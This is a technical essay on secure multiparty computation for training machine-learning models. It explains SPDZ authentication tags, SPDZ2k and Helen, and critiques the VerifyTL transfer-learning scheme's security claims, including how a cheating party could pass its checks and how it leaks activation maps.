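A failed test hurts a cheat's reputation only if the others can tell who cheated. A model can perform poorly for many innocent reasons, such as mislabelled records, badly chosen training settings or a software bug. A semi-honest protocol also has no step that identifies a server whose messages were wrong. The servers could in principle find the culprit by revealing all their stored shares and messages and replaying the run, but this would expose the training data they were trying to protect.

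An auditor whom everybody trusts could do the replay in private. Ion and colleagues mean this sort of outside enforcement when they mention contracts and code audits, and it is probably the best answer to the attack study. Someone at the cheating firm has to alter the software, and coworkers, logs or an inspection might expose the change. Jagielski and colleagues tested what other participants could notice in the model, not what an audit might find. But a group that depends on audits is no longer relying on reputation alone, and its security is only as good as this verification procedure outside the protocol.

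A cheating party can also gain less from advertising measurement than from training. Google's protocol outputs only a count and a total, which leaves either company little room to hide a useful secret. A model has thousands or millions of weights and can be queried on any input, so there are far more places to hide a change.

### How far the attacks carry over to real systems

The success rates come from a simulator, and the attacks might do worse on a working system. Real MPC systems use integers that wrap around, and they round the results of multiplications, so an error that works with ordinary decimal numbers might wrap around or be rounded away. This seems unlikely to defeat the attacks altogether, because the attacker knows the number format and can plan for it.

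The study has no evidence about large neural networks, which may respond differently to small errors. This objection is weaker than it first appears, because few people train large networks in MPC and the models in the study are close to what people can train this way. Jin and colleagues know of no one who has trained even ResNet-18, a fairly small image network by current standards, entirely in MPC.

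The study separates servers from data owners, so its results probably understate the threat from hospitals that do their own computing. Such a hospital could do everything that the study's attacker can, and it would also know its own records. It could also plant a backdoor by poisoning those records, which no choice of protocol would prevent, so the choice matters most for a server with no data of its own.

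No one appears to have published a replication or rebuttal of the study by December 2026. The closest thing to a reply is the work of Jin and colleagues, which shares an author, Rahul Rachuri, with the study. They cite the study for the claim that the reputational and legal consequences of cheating outweigh the gains, but the study describes that argument in order to challenge it. They add that replacing their semi-honest building blocks with malicious-secure ones would protect the servers' computation against active cheating.

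Their system defends against membership inference with differential privacy, in which the servers add random noise calibrated to limit how much any one record can affect what they release. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an attack tested by Jin and colleagues scored 0.68 against a model trained without noise and at most 0.52 against theirs. However, this was an outsider's attack on an honestly trained model. The servers compute the noise themselves, and the privacy proofs assume that they do so correctly, so neither the proofs nor the test covers a server that tampers with the training or the noise. The noise also reduced accuracy in that setting from 93.5% to below 75%, which would make a further loss of 2% or 4% from tampering even harder to notice.

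Better tests might catch more of the attacks, and Jagielski and colleagues suggest some partial checks, but testing from the outside has limits. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) considers a company that offers private training as a service. In principle, the company can build the service to behave properly on almost all data but drop its privacy protection when the data contain a secret signal. No efficient test that only submits data and looks at the results can find this, because the tester would have to guess the signal. The company has more power than a server that can only add errors to hidden products, so the result does not mean that such a server could do the same.

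*Synopsis* (2025), a system for finding trends in private text messages, uses malicious security even though a single organisation controls all the code. The paper acknowledges that the organisation could rewrite the software to get at future messages, which no protocol would prevent. The main reason for using malicious security is that it alerts some party in the system if something goes wrong.

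## Making tampering fail with authenticated shares

Two large North American banks wanted to train a model together to detect money laundering. *Helen* (Zheng, Popa and colleagues, 2019) reports that the banks were not comfortable relying on a competitor's good behaviour to keep their data secret. Such participants need a protocol in which each has to trust only itself.

The SPDZ family of protocols guards against tampering by attaching a message authentication code, or tag, to every secret value. A party that alters a value can produce the matching tag only by a lucky guess. *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption* (Damgård, Pastro and colleagues, 2012) introduced the first SPDZ protocol, named after the initials of its four inventors. *VerifyTL* builds on SPDZ.

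### A key that nobody knows

Each party begins with only a share of a random secret key α. The tag of a value x is the product αx, which the parties also hold in shares. For every secret value, a hospital stores a share of the value and a share of its tag. It uses the same key share for all values.

In the protocol that SPDZ improved on, every party had its own key and used it to check everyone's shares, so n parties needed about n² tags for each value. Damgård and colleagues tag the value itself under a single key, so each party stores one tag share however many others take part. The parties need the key to check a tag, but anyone who knows the key can forge tags. SPDZ therefore keeps the key in shares and controls the order in which the parties reveal information.

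Adding the tags of two secrets gives the tag of their sum, because αx + αy = α(x + y). Suppose the key is 17 and the hospitals work modulo 101. The tag of 25 is 17 × 25, which is 21, and the tag of 7 is 18. These add up to 39, which is also 17 × 32, the tag of 25 + 7. The hospitals can therefore add their tag shares just as they add their data shares, without exchanging messages. Multiplying by a public number works the same way. To add a public number c to a secret, each hospital also adds c times its key share to its tag share. Once a multiplication triple has tags, the hospitals can use these operations alone to compute a tag for the product of two secrets.

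### Checking an opened value

When the hospitals open a value, each computes a check share by multiplying its key share by the opened value and subtracting the result from its tag share. If the opened value is correct, the check shares add up to αx − αx, which is 0. Suppose hospital B should announce 86 as its share of 25, but announces 89.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
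| Key α | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Value x | 40 | 86 | 25 |
| Tag αx | 70 | 52 | 21 |
| Check shares if B is honest | 46 | 55 | 0 |
| Announced shares if B cheats | 40 | 89 | 28 |
| Check shares if B cheats | 31 | 19 | 50 |

Hospital A's last entry is 70 − 5 × 28, and B's is 52 − 12 × 28. Their total is 50 instead of 0, so the hospitals abort.

B could try to lie about its check share as well. It added 3 to the value, so it would have to add 3 × 17, or 51, to its check share and announce 70 instead of 19. To calculate that 51, B would need the whole key, 17, but it has only its own share, 12. All 101 possible keys look equally likely to B, so its chance of passing is 1 in 101. With a 64-bit prime, the size Damgård and colleagues used in their tests, the chance is about 1 in 10¹⁹.

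The hospitals must commit to their check shares before either reveals one. Otherwise B could wait until A announced 31 and then answer with 70.

A failed check reveals the key to B, which knows that it added 3 and can work out from the total of 50 that α is 17. The hospitals therefore have to discard the key and all the material tagged with it before they try again. But the failed check reveals nothing about A's data, because the total depends only on the key and B's error. For the same reason, B cannot limit its risk of detection to cases where A's records are worth stealing.

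In the original SPDZ, the parties opened the key α at the end of every computation, after committing to their tag shares. The version in the table, which *SPDZ2k* (Cramer, Damgård and colleagues, 2018) presents, never opens α, so the parties can keep using it after a successful check.

### Checking many values at once

Every multiplication opens two values, so a training run may open billions. Checking each one as it is opened would add a lot of communication. In SPDZ, the parties keep computing with unchecked values and check them all together before they open the output.

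The parties multiply each opened value by its own random number, add up the results, and check the total. Without the random numbers, B could add 3 to one value and subtract 3 from another, and the total would not change. If the random numbers are 7 and 40, these two errors combine to 7 × 3 − 40 × 3, which is 2 modulo 101, and the check most likely fails. The errors cancel only if the two random numbers are equal. The parties must draw these numbers after they have opened the values, so that B cannot choose its errors to fit.

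Damgård and colleagues draw only one random number, e, and use its powers e, e², e³ and so on as the multipliers. For T opened values, the combined error is then a polynomial in e of degree at most T, so at most T choices of e can make it zero. With a billion values and a 64-bit prime, the probability that the errors cancel is roughly one in ten billion.

The parties can safely keep computing with numbers that could be wrong, because the values they open during a multiplication reveal nothing about the data and the output stays in shares until the check has passed. The additive errors that Jagielski and colleagues used to plant backdoors would make the check fail, so nobody would receive the tampered model. The parties could still lose a week of training to an error made on the first day, unless they also run the check at intervals.

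### Tagging inputs and triples

A hospital doesn't know the key, so it cannot compute the tag of its own data. The parties therefore prepare tagged shares of a random number r and reveal r only to hospital A. If r is 30 and A's relapse count is 12, A announces 12 − 30, which is 83 modulo 101. The parties then add 83 to the shared r to get tagged shares of 12. After that, A cannot use 12 in one part of the computation and 40 in another, although it could have entered 40 at the start.

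Multiplication triples need tags as well. Damgård and colleagues make the tagged triples with somewhat homomorphic encryption, which allows a limited amount of arithmetic on encrypted numbers. A corrupted party can still introduce an error into a triple, so that c does not equal ab. The tags would not reveal this, because they would match the wrong c.

The parties therefore test each triple (a, b, c) against another triple (f, g, h). They draw a random t, open ρ = ta − f and σ = b − g, and compute

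tc − h − σf − ρg − σρ.

If both triples are correct, the result is 0. Otherwise, it is t times the error in c, minus the error in h. Suppose a = 5, b = 4 and c = 21 instead of 20, while the other triple is correct. With t = 10, the result is 10, and the parties abort. To escape detection, a cheater must make the error in h exactly t times the error in c before anyone knows t. The parties throw away (f, g, h) after the test.

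In the 2012 tests, three computers on a local network needed about 13 milliseconds to prepare each multiplication and 0.05 milliseconds to carry it out. At that rate, a million multiplications would have taken more than three and a half hours to prepare and 50 seconds to carry out. Later covert variants of SPDZ offer a weaker guarantee for the preparation.

### Why ordinary computer integers need extra bits

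The argument that B must guess the key depends on the modulus being prime. If B changes a value by δ and its check share by Δ, B passes the check only when αδ = Δ. Modulo a prime, every nonzero δ has an inverse, so exactly one key α satisfies the equation.

Processors, however, work most naturally modulo 2³² or 2⁶⁴, where division by an even number is not always possible. With eight-bit integers, which wrap round at 256, adding 128 to a value changes the correct tag by 128α. If the key α is even, this is a multiple of 256, so the tag doesn't change. For example, with a key of 18, the values 25 and 153 both have the tag 194. B can therefore add 128, leave its check share alone, and pass half the time, because half of the possible keys are even.

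Larger integers do not help, because an error of 2⁶³ passes half the time with 64-bit integers too. Such an error can do a lot of damage because it flips the leading bit, which programs normally use for the sign. In eight bits, for example, flipping that bit turns 25 into 153, which represents −103.

*SPDZ2k* solves this by adding s extra bits. To protect k-bit numbers, the parties compute modulo 2ᵏ⁺ˢ and choose an s-bit key, but only the last k bits of a value count. If k and s are both 8, the parties work modulo 65,536 with a key between 0 and 255. An error of 128 now changes the tag by 128α, which differs for each of the 256 keys, so B's chance of passing the check falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 256. An error of 32,768 would still pass half the time, but it wouldn't change the last eight bits, so the protected number would stay the same.

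The general argument is similar. An error matters only if it changes the last k bits, which means that the largest power of 2 dividing it, 2ᵛ, is smaller than 2ᵏ. Dividing the equation by 2ᵛ leaves an odd error, which can always be divided out. More than s bits of the equation remain, enough to determine the whole key, so the cheat passes with probability at most 2⁻ˢ.

Checking many values at once is harder to analyse here, because a random combination may be divisible by a high power of 2. A simple argument shows only that tampering goes undetected with probability at most 2⁻ˢᐟ², or about one in four billion for s = 64. Cramer and colleagues improve this bound to 2⁻ˢ(1 + s/2), which is about 2⁻⁵⁹ for the same s. Escudero, Xing and Yuan, in *More Efficient Dishonest Majority Secure Computation over Z2k via Galois Rings*, replace the extra bits with a larger algebraic structure called a Galois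 ring.

The extra bits mean that making triples takes roughly twice as much communication as in MASCOT, a comparable method for prime moduli. But the parties can use their processors' built-in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, which Damgård, Escudero and colleagues use for machine learning in *New Primitives for Actively-Secure MPC over Rings*. SPDZ2k is the malicious-secure protocol that tripled the running time in the tests in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*.

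### Helen: training for parties that trust only themselves

SPDZ can compute any function, so a consortium could run an ordinary training algorithm inside it. Zheng and colleagues tried this with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts a model after every small batch of records. They estimated that four parties, each with 100,000 records of 90 features, would need three months to train a linear regression. Their system, Helen, took less than three hours.

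Helen trains regularised linear models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of features and penalise large weights. One example is LASSO, which sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Cancer researchers and financial analysts use such models widely, partly because they are easy to interpret. Helen does not train logistic regressions or neural networks. It is designed for groups of about ten organisations, each with up to millions of records but only tens or hundreds of features.

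Much of Helen's speed comes from its training algorithm, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). Party i has a table of features Xᵢ and a list of outcomes yᵢ. It summarises them once, as

Aᵢ = (XᵢᵀXᵢ + ρI)⁻¹ and bᵢ = Xᵢᵀyᵢ,

where ρ is a public constant and I is the identity matrix. The parties then repeat three steps.

1. Each party computes weights that fit its own data but stay close to the shared weights z: wᵢ = Aᵢ(bᵢ + ρ(z − uᵢ)).
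2. The parties average wᵢ + uᵢ over everyone. For LASSO, they also move each average towards zero by a fixed amount to get the new z. If the amount is 0.5, then 2.3 becomes 1.8 and 0.3 becomes 0.
3. Each party adds wᵢ − z to uᵢ, its running total of how far its own weights have differed from the shared ones.

Ten rounds were often enough. With 90 features, Aᵢ has 8,100 entries and bᵢ has 90, whether the party holds a thousand records or a million. The parties use cryptography only on these summaries and on the weights, so the cryptographic work doesn't grow with the number of records.

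The shared weights stay encrypted during training, and only all the parties together can decrypt them. The encryption lets each party do the first step on its own computer by multiplying the encrypted weights by its unencrypted summaries. The parties use SPDZ for the second step.

Helen binds each party to its input by having it broadcast encrypted summaries of its data before training starts. In every round, each party then proves that it used those same summaries. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Without these checks, a party could switch data partway through training, or copy another party's encrypted input and so steer the final model towards revealing the other party's data.

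A dishonest party might also broadcast an A and a b that could not have come from the same dataset. Having the parties recompute the summaries jointly would be slow, because it would involve every record and a matrix inversion. Instead, each party splits its own table into simpler matrices, a standard operation called singular value decomposition, and proves that

A = VΘVᵀ and b = VΣy*.

Here V is orthogonal (VᵀV = I), Σ is diagonal with entries σ, Θ is diagonal with entries 1/(σ² + ρ), and y* is a short list derived from the outcomes. The other parties need to check only multiplications of small matrices. A party can choose V, Σ and y* freely, but it could have chosen its records freely anyway. The proof shows that the summaries fit some dataset, which may still be false.

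A random combination saves work here too. To prove that Z is the product of two 90 × 90 matrices X and Y, a party would ordinarily prove 729,000 separate multiplications. In Helen, the party receives a random list of multipliers t and proves that tZ = (tX)Y, which requires proving only 8,100 multiplications.

Zheng and colleagues ran four parties on servers in Oregon and Northern Virginia and compared Helen with gradient descent in SPDZ.

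| | Gas sensor data, 16 features | Song data, 90 features |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up with 1,000 records per party | 21.5 times | 9.1 times |
| Largest speed-up | 20,689 times, with 1 million records per party | 911 times, with 100,000 records per party |
| Largest speed-up over the baseline's offline phase alone | 1,540 times | 98 times |

The largest figures need caution. Most of the gradient descent programs were too big to compile, so Zheng and colleagues extrapolated their online running times. The baseline's online phase also did not run in parallel. The last row of the table avoids both problems by counting that phase as taking no time, and Helen is still much faster. The abstract reports a speedup of up to five orders of magnitude, but a factor of 20,689 is a little over four.

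Helen was about as accurate as ordinary training on pooled, unencrypted data. With 100,000 records per party, both methods' predictions of a song's year were off by 6.80 years on average.

### Newer systems

Federated learning needs less joint computation than Helen, because each participant trains alone and the secure protocol only has to combine the updates. *AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses SPDZ2k tags for this combining step. Participants secret-share their updates between two servers, which discard unusually large updates and average the rest. The tags authenticate the servers' computation but not the training on each participant's computer.

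AlphaFL has two variants. In the faster one, each participant learns the whole key and computes the tags for its own update. This is secure only if no participant colludes with a server, because a server that obtained the key could forge tags. The other variant withstands such collusion by using a much heavier protocol for submitting updates.

For 40 participants and a model with 100,000 parameters, the faster variant took 7.15 seconds to combine one round of updates and sent 3.14 gigabytes of data. The collusion-resistant variant took 111.11 seconds and sent 129.14 gigabytes. Elsa, an earlier system that protects participants' privacy but does not guarantee a correct result, took 3.99 seconds. The abstract gives AlphaFL's overhead over Elsa as 25% to 79%, but this applies only to the faster variant, which assumes no collusion. These times exclude local training and the offline phase.

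Cryptographers are also making the underlying protocols more efficient. *Malicious Security Comes Free in SPDZ* (Li and Song, 2026) reduces communication to 4n numbers per multiplication among n parties, which matches the best semi-honest version. Earlier malicious-secure protocols needed at least 10n or an additional encryption scheme, so five parties now send 20 numbers instead of 50. The parties check the whole computation at the end instead of tagging every intermediate value, and this check takes far less communication than the computation itself. "Free" refers to communication, and assumes that the parties can expand short random seeds into the triples and related material they need.

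In *Dishonest-Majority Secure Computation via PIR-Authenticated Multiplication Triples*, Boyle, Gilboa and colleagues (2026) identify making tagged triples as the main bottleneck. They use untagged triples and authenticate the result another way. For two parties computing on single bits, this takes between an eighth and a third as much computation.

Neural networks remain harder to protect this way. *CompactTag* (Wang, Sarkar et al., 2023) aims to reduce the computation that tags add to them. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang et al., 2026) handles large language models with malicious security, up to 18.9 times as fast as earlier frameworks, but it only runs models that are already trained. Protocols exist for training neural networks when most of the parties are malicious, but new training systems still often assume much weaker adversaries. Zhou's *Scalable Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training over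 Z2k*, for example, requires semi-honest parties and an honest majority.

### What it means to tolerate n − 1 corrupted parties

If ten hospitals use Helen or SPDZ, nine of them can collude and still learn nothing about the tenth hospital's records beyond what the model reveals. They also cannot get the tenth hospital to accept a wrongly computed model.

The tenth hospital cannot be sure of receiving a model, however, because any one participant can stop the run. In SPDZ, a participant can do this by announcing a wrong check share, even if every opened value was correct. In Helen, it can refuse to help decrypt the final weights. Even without malice, if each of ten hospitals has a 1% chance of dropping out for good, almost one run in ten will fail.

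Zheng and colleagues consider it easy to detect a party that takes the model and leaves the others without one, and they suggest leaving the punishment to the law. But legal punishment requires identifying the culprit, which SPDZ doesn't always do. If a check fails when two hospitals work together, the honest one knows that the other is to blame, but among three or more, the failed check shows only that someone cheated. Damgård and colleagues write that identifying the cheater is possible, but they did not know how to do it without making the amount of work grow faster than the number of parties. In Helen, a false proof or a missing contribution to the decryption identifies the party responsible, but a failed tag check in the SPDZ steps does not. A hospital could therefore join a rival consortium to sabotage it, possibly without the others finding out which member was responsible.

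Hospitals that worry more about sabotage than about spying could choose a protocol that assumes an honest majority, which can be designed to finish even when a minority cheats or drops out. But a colluding majority could then read everyone's data.

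## VerifyTL, a transfer-learning scheme for corrupted data domains

Training a whole neural network on authenticated shares is slow, so in VerifyTL, Ma and colleagues use shares for only one step. Each data domain trains an image classifier on its own computer without cryptography, and the domains use SPDZ to combine the features their classifiers extract from the images. Ma and colleagues claim covert security even if an adversary controls n − 1 of the n domains.

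### Transfer in both directions

In ordinary transfer learning, the source domain gets nothing in return for its knowledge. Ma and colleagues point out that collecting and labelling data costs money, so organisations may not want to be sources. In VerifyTL, every domain both gives and receives knowledge. A clinic with 1,000 labelled scans would end up with its own model that also draws on the other clinics' scans, whereas in federated learning all the clinics would train one shared model.

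Cross-stitch networks already allowed two-way transfer by connecting two neural networks at several layers, so that each can use the features the other extracts. However, they link only two participants and don't keep the participants' data private. VerifyTL adds secret sharing and tags, and extends the method to more than two domains.

### How the domains mix their representations

The classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters over an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers showing where a pattern, such as a vertical edge, occurs. A pooling layer then shrinks the grids, and the result is called an activation map. The domains agree on one architecture in advance, so their maps have the same shape. In LeNet, the small network used in most of the experiments, an image of 28 × 28 pixels becomes 864 numbers after the first pooling layer and 192 after the second.

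Suppose that at one position domain A's map contains 0.5 and domain B's contains 0.8. The domains proceed as follows.

1. Each domain trains its network on its own images, then runs the images through it as far as a pooling layer to extract the activation maps.
2. Secret sharing needs whole numbers, so each domain multiplies its values by 256 and rounds down. A's 0.5 becomes 128 and B's 0.8 becomes 204.
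3. Each domain chooses weights for its own values and everyone else's. A might choose 0.9 for its own and 0.1 for B's. The domains split the values and the weights into shares and distribute them.
4. They multiply and add the shares with SPDZ. A's mixed value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53. If B also gives its own values a weight of 0.9, its mixed value is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77.
5. They check the tags and abort if the check fails. Otherwise they open the mixed values.
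6. Each domain puts the mixed values in place of its own, runs them through the rest of its network, compares the prediction with the correct label and adjusts the network.

For n domains, the mixed value of domain i is

x̃ᵢ = θᵢ₁x₁ + θᵢ₂x₂ + … + θᵢₙxₙ.

Ma and colleagues call a domain's list of weights its degree vector, and all the lists together the degree matrix. The matrix should be symmetric, so A gives B's values the same weight as B gives A's. They call the mixing step the cross unit when there are two domains and the weave unit when there are more, but the computation is the same. The domains repeat this step for every position in the map, after both pooling layers, throughout training.

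B's mixed value contains A's 0.5, so A's early layers affect both A's errors and B's. The formulas for adjusting the networks account for this, but the protocol has no step in which B sends A the information A needs. Ma and colleagues also do not explain which of B's images they mix with which of A's, or whether a finished model still needs the other domains' maps to classify a new image.

### The 2020 results

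Ma and colleagues tested VerifyTL on two image datasets with the same format, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They used 2 to 10 domains, normally with 1,000 training images each, and ran the experiments on a six-core computer. None of the experiments included a corrupted domain, so they measure the scheme's accuracy and speed when everyone behaves honestly.

| Method | Domains | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST | Training time |
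|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 1 | 74.6% | 73.6% | 0.32 hours |
| Cross-stitch network, no privacy | 2 | 87.4% | 86.8% | 0.37 hours |
| Federated learning with encrypted parameters | 5 | 92.3% | 90.2% | 14.8 hours |
| VerifyTL | 5 | 98.2% | 97.6% | 1.31 hours |

The gain from 74.6% to 98.2% compares one domain of 1,000 images with five domains totalling 5,000. With two domains, VerifyTL reached 90.4% on MNIST. The same scheme without cryptography reached 90.6%, so converting the values to whole numbers barely reduced accuracy. The paper doesn't include a single network trained on all 5,000 images, which would show how close mixing comes to pooling the data.

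The figure for training alone is probably too low to be a fair baseline. The networks trained in batches of 128 images, so a domain with 1,000 images made about eight weight updates per pass, or about 80 over ten passes. A domain training alone might have done much better if it had trained for longer.

The 97.6% on Fashion-MNIST is surprisingly high, since much larger networks trained on all 60,000 images usually score slightly less. The result may be this high because the other domains' maps still fed into the models during testing. If the domains also matched their images by label, the maps would have contained information about the correct label. The paper does not describe the test procedure in enough detail to rule this out.

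Another experiment varied the weights. Domain A had 1,000 images and domain B had 5,000. Ma and colleagues write that A's accuracy increases as it gives more weight to B's values, because B has more data. Their own figures are the other way round:

| A's weight for its own values | A's weight for B's values | A's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 97.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 93.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 91.3% |

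The decline may occur because two networks that train separately can use the same filter position for different patterns. A number that indicates a vertical edge in A's map might indicate a curve in B's, so a large share of B's numbers could disrupt the later layers of A's network.

In the other experiments, Ma and colleagues set the weight for every other domain's values to 0.1, which matches the figures but not the explanation. Each domain gives the remaining weight to its own values, so that weight falls from 0.9 with two domains to 0.6 with five. With ten domains it would be 0.1 and all ten would receive the same plain average, but the accuracy results only go up to five domains.

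Training two domains for ten passes took 44.8 minutes, compared with 19.2 minutes without cryptography. The second figure is a slightly doubtful baseline, because the same time (0.32 hours) is also given for one domain training alone. VerifyTL still clearly takes much less computation than training an entire network on shares, because the domains do all the filtering and adjusting on unencrypted numbers.

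Verification takes up much of the mixing time. With ten domains, computing one mixed value took 6.93 milliseconds with the tag check and 2.14 milliseconds without it. The first map has 864 positions and the second has 192, so mixing both takes about 7.3 seconds for each set of ten images, one from every domain. If the domains processed these sets one after another, ten passes through 1,000 images per domain would take about 20 hours. Ma and colleagues shortened their runs by working in parallel.

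Their analysis of overhead leaves out the offline phase, which could easily account for most of the total. Two domains need four multiplications per position, or 4,224 for each pair of images, and a run of ten passes needs about 42 million. In 2012, Damgård and colleagues measured a preparation time of 13 milliseconds per multiplication. At that rate, the offline phase would take more than six days. Newer methods are much faster, but a domain estimating VerifyTL's total overhead would still need to include preparation time.

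### Whether the scheme is covertly secure

Ma and colleagues describe covert adversaries as Aumann and Lindell do, but do not state a deterrence factor. Their security definition is the ordinary comparison with an ideal world, with no "cheat" instruction and no requirement to identify anyone.

The security proof for VerifyTL covers a semi-honest adversary and then a malicious one. This would be more than enough if the proof worked, because security against malicious adversaries normally implies covert security. The paper seems to use "covert" loosely for protocols with tags. Its comparison of earlier systems lists Helen as covert, although the full title of the Helen paper includes "maliciously secure". It lists another transfer-learning scheme, also based on SPDZ, as malicious.

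The claim is also broader than the proof. Ma and colleagues describe an adversary that corrupts a changing set of domains, but the part of the proof that covers malicious adversaries assumes that the set is fixed from the start.

As in SPDZ, a failed tag check among three or more domains does not identify the cheater, so Aumann and Lindell's theorem linking malicious to covert security does not apply to the scheme.

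### How a cheater could pass the check

The check as printed would also miss a lot of cheating, because VerifyTL uses integers modulo 2¹²⁸ for the data, the key and the tags alike. A cheater can add 2¹²⁷ to an opened value, and the tag stays correct whenever the key is even. Cramer and colleagues had fixed this weakness two years earlier in *SPDZ2k* by adding extra bits.

Checking many values together makes this worse. The domains first multiply each opened value by a random number. If that number is even, the error disappears modulo 2¹²⁸, whatever the key is. If it is odd, the error still passes when the key is even. The cheater therefore escapes detection three times out of four:

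1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

So even if the check identified the culprit, the deterrence factor could be at most 1/4.

An error of 2¹²⁷ is a crude form of sabotage because it turns an ordinary activation into an enormous number. VerifyTL is supposed to limit results to a range of about −1 to 1, so 0.53 would probably come out as −1. A cheater could use this weakness to corrupt the values at positions it chose, and the tags would fail to detect three out of four attempts. It could not change 0.53 to 0.54, because an error that small has a negligible chance of passing.

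A more serious problem is that VerifyTL's algorithm omits the step in which SPDZ's parties commit to their check shares before revealing them. A corrupted domain can therefore wait for the others to announce their shares, then announce whatever number makes the check pass. This works for an error of any size, including one too small to notice in the finished model. As written, the algorithm gives no guaranteed chance of catching a domain that announces its share last.

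The proof for more than two domains also contains a mistake. It treats the tag αx as the sum of each domain's key share times its own share of x. In the earlier two-hospital example, the key shares were 5 and 12 and the shares of the value were 40 and 86, so this formula gives 5 × 40 + 12 × 86, which is 20 modulo 101. The correct tag was 21. The formula omits the products of one party's key share and the other's share of the value, which neither party can compute alone. SPDZ's method of tagging inputs avoids the problem.

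If the domains computed tags this way, nearly every honest run would abort. The software that Ma and colleagues tested must therefore differ from the formula in the proof, and it may differ in the other respects too. All these faults have standard remedies. A commitment step would stop the last domain to reveal its share from adjusting it. The mixed values need far fewer than 128 bits, so the domains could reserve 64 of the bits for the data and use a 64-bit key, as in *SPDZ2k*, without needing larger integers. Tampering with the mixing would then almost always lead to an abort, though the domains still couldn't identify who tampered.

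### What the mixed values reveal

Even a perfect check would not keep the representations private, because a domain can often work them out from the output it is supposed to receive. Ma and colleagues do not analyse this leak, and the calculations below are not from their paper.

In the example, A holds 0.5, has chosen the weights 0.9 and 0.1, and receives 0.53. A's own value contributed 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The remaining 0.08 must be a tenth of B's value, so B's value is 0.8. A has followed the protocol exactly, so there is no deviation for the tags to detect. A trusted party would have given A the same 0.53, so every definition of security discussed so far permits this leak, including the one for malicious adversaries.

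A can do the same at every position and recover B's entire activation map, which the secret sharing was meant to hide. Ma and colleagues themselves warn that such representations can allow membership inference or the reconstruction of training data. A may not be able to rebuild the original image from the first map, even though the map has 864 numbers and the image only 784 pixels, because filtering and pooling lose some detail and A does not know B's filters. But A has a network of the same design and could use it to study how maps relate to images.

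With three domains, one curious participant learns less. Suppose A holds 0.5, B holds 0.6 and C holds 0.8, and A uses the default weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A receives 0.54. It can subtract its own contribution of 0.40 and divide the remaining 0.14 by 0.1, but it then knows only that B's and C's values add up to 1.4. If B tells A that its value is 0.6, the two of them know that C's is 0.8.

The same subtraction works for any number of domains. If all but domain n collude, domain i can compute

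xₙ = (x̃ᵢ − θᵢ₁x₁ − … − θᵢ,ₙ₋₁xₙ₋₁) / θᵢₙ,

because its accomplices supply every other number on the right. The only exception is a weight of zero for domain n, in which case domain i gains nothing from domain n's data either. So the scheme fails to keep the representations private in exactly the case for which it claims to, when n − 1 domains are corrupted. With two domains, a single curious participant is enough.

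Smaller groups may also succeed, since every colluding domain receives its own mixed value. Suppose A and B want to learn the values of C and D. A weights them by 0.1 and 0.3, and B weights them by 0.3 and 0.1. After removing their own contributions, A and B can solve the resulting two equations for the two unknowns. Half of the domains could therefore be enough if they choose suitable weights. The default weights would prevent this, because every equation would contain the same sum.

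The leak may be even larger. In the description of the weave unit, the domains open a list with one mixed value per domain, and it is unclear whether each domain sees only its own entry. If A sees the whole list in a run with five domains, it has five equations for the five values at each position. The weights are secret, but if everyone uses the defaults, A knows them and can solve for every domain's values without an accomplice.

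### Whether rounding helps

Rounding leaves A slightly uncertain about B's number, but hardly enough to keep it private. The whole-number forms of A's weights are 230 and 25, so A's mixed value before the final rounding is 230 × 128 + 25 × 204 = 34,540. Dividing by 256 and rounding down gives 134. A would have received the same result if B's number had been anything from 195 to 204, which leaves ten candidates, corresponding to activations between about 0.76 and 0.80.

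The uncertainty shrinks as the weight grows. If A gives B's values a weight of 0.5, only two candidates remain. Collusion also narrows the range, because each colluder sees a different rounded mixture of the same secret. In the example with three domains, A's and B's results each leave ten candidates for C's number, but only five are on both lists.

The domains may not even have this protection. Rounding a number while it is still split into shares requires a special protocol, and Damgård and colleagues designed one for computer integers in *New Primitives for Actively-Secure MPC over Rings*. Ma and colleagues do not describe such a protocol, so the domains may well open the full 34,540 and round it afterwards. A could then subtract 29,440 for its own contribution, divide by 25 and get exactly 204.

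A dishonest domain can get B's map more easily by giving its own values a weight of 0 and B's a weight of 1, so that the protocol outputs B's map directly. The degree matrix is supposed to be symmetric, which would require B to agree to the same weight, but the weights are secret and the protocol never compares them. Choosing strange weights would count as choosing an input, which a tag check does not prevent.

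VerifyTL uses neither of two methods that could prevent this leak. The domains could keep the mixed values in shares and train the remaining layers inside the secure computation, but this would be slower, because VerifyTL gets its speed from returning each domain's mixed values as ordinary numbers. Adding random noise would add less overhead but reduce accuracy somewhat, and the domains would need enough noise to hide individual activations over many rounds of training.

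### The journal version and later work

Ma and colleagues published a journal version of VerifyTL in *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* in 2023. In the abstract, they no longer mention covert adversaries and describe the scheme as secure against a malicious adversary that controls up to n − 1 domains. They also list "malicious security" as a keyword. They replace the cross and weave units with a single transfer unit and report tests on four datasets instead of two.

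The new label fits the proof, which never had a deterrence factor, but it is a stronger claim, and the check as printed in 2020 would fall even further short of it. The leak through the mixed values requires no cheating, so the new label does not affect it. The abstract still contains the claim that privacy holds when n − 1 domains are corrupted.

VerifyTL does not seem to have had a direct successor by December 2026, and nobody appears to have reproduced its results. Related research has continued with other tools. *SecTL* (Madi, Stan and colleagues) combines encryption that allows computation on encrypted data with proofs that the computation was correct. It uses transfer learning to reduce the amount of work on encrypted data, but it only runs a model and does not train one jointly. *Privacy-preserving and verifiable convolution neural network inference and training in cloud computing*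 (Cao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does address training, but for networks that run in the cloud.

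## Whether being caught deters a cheater

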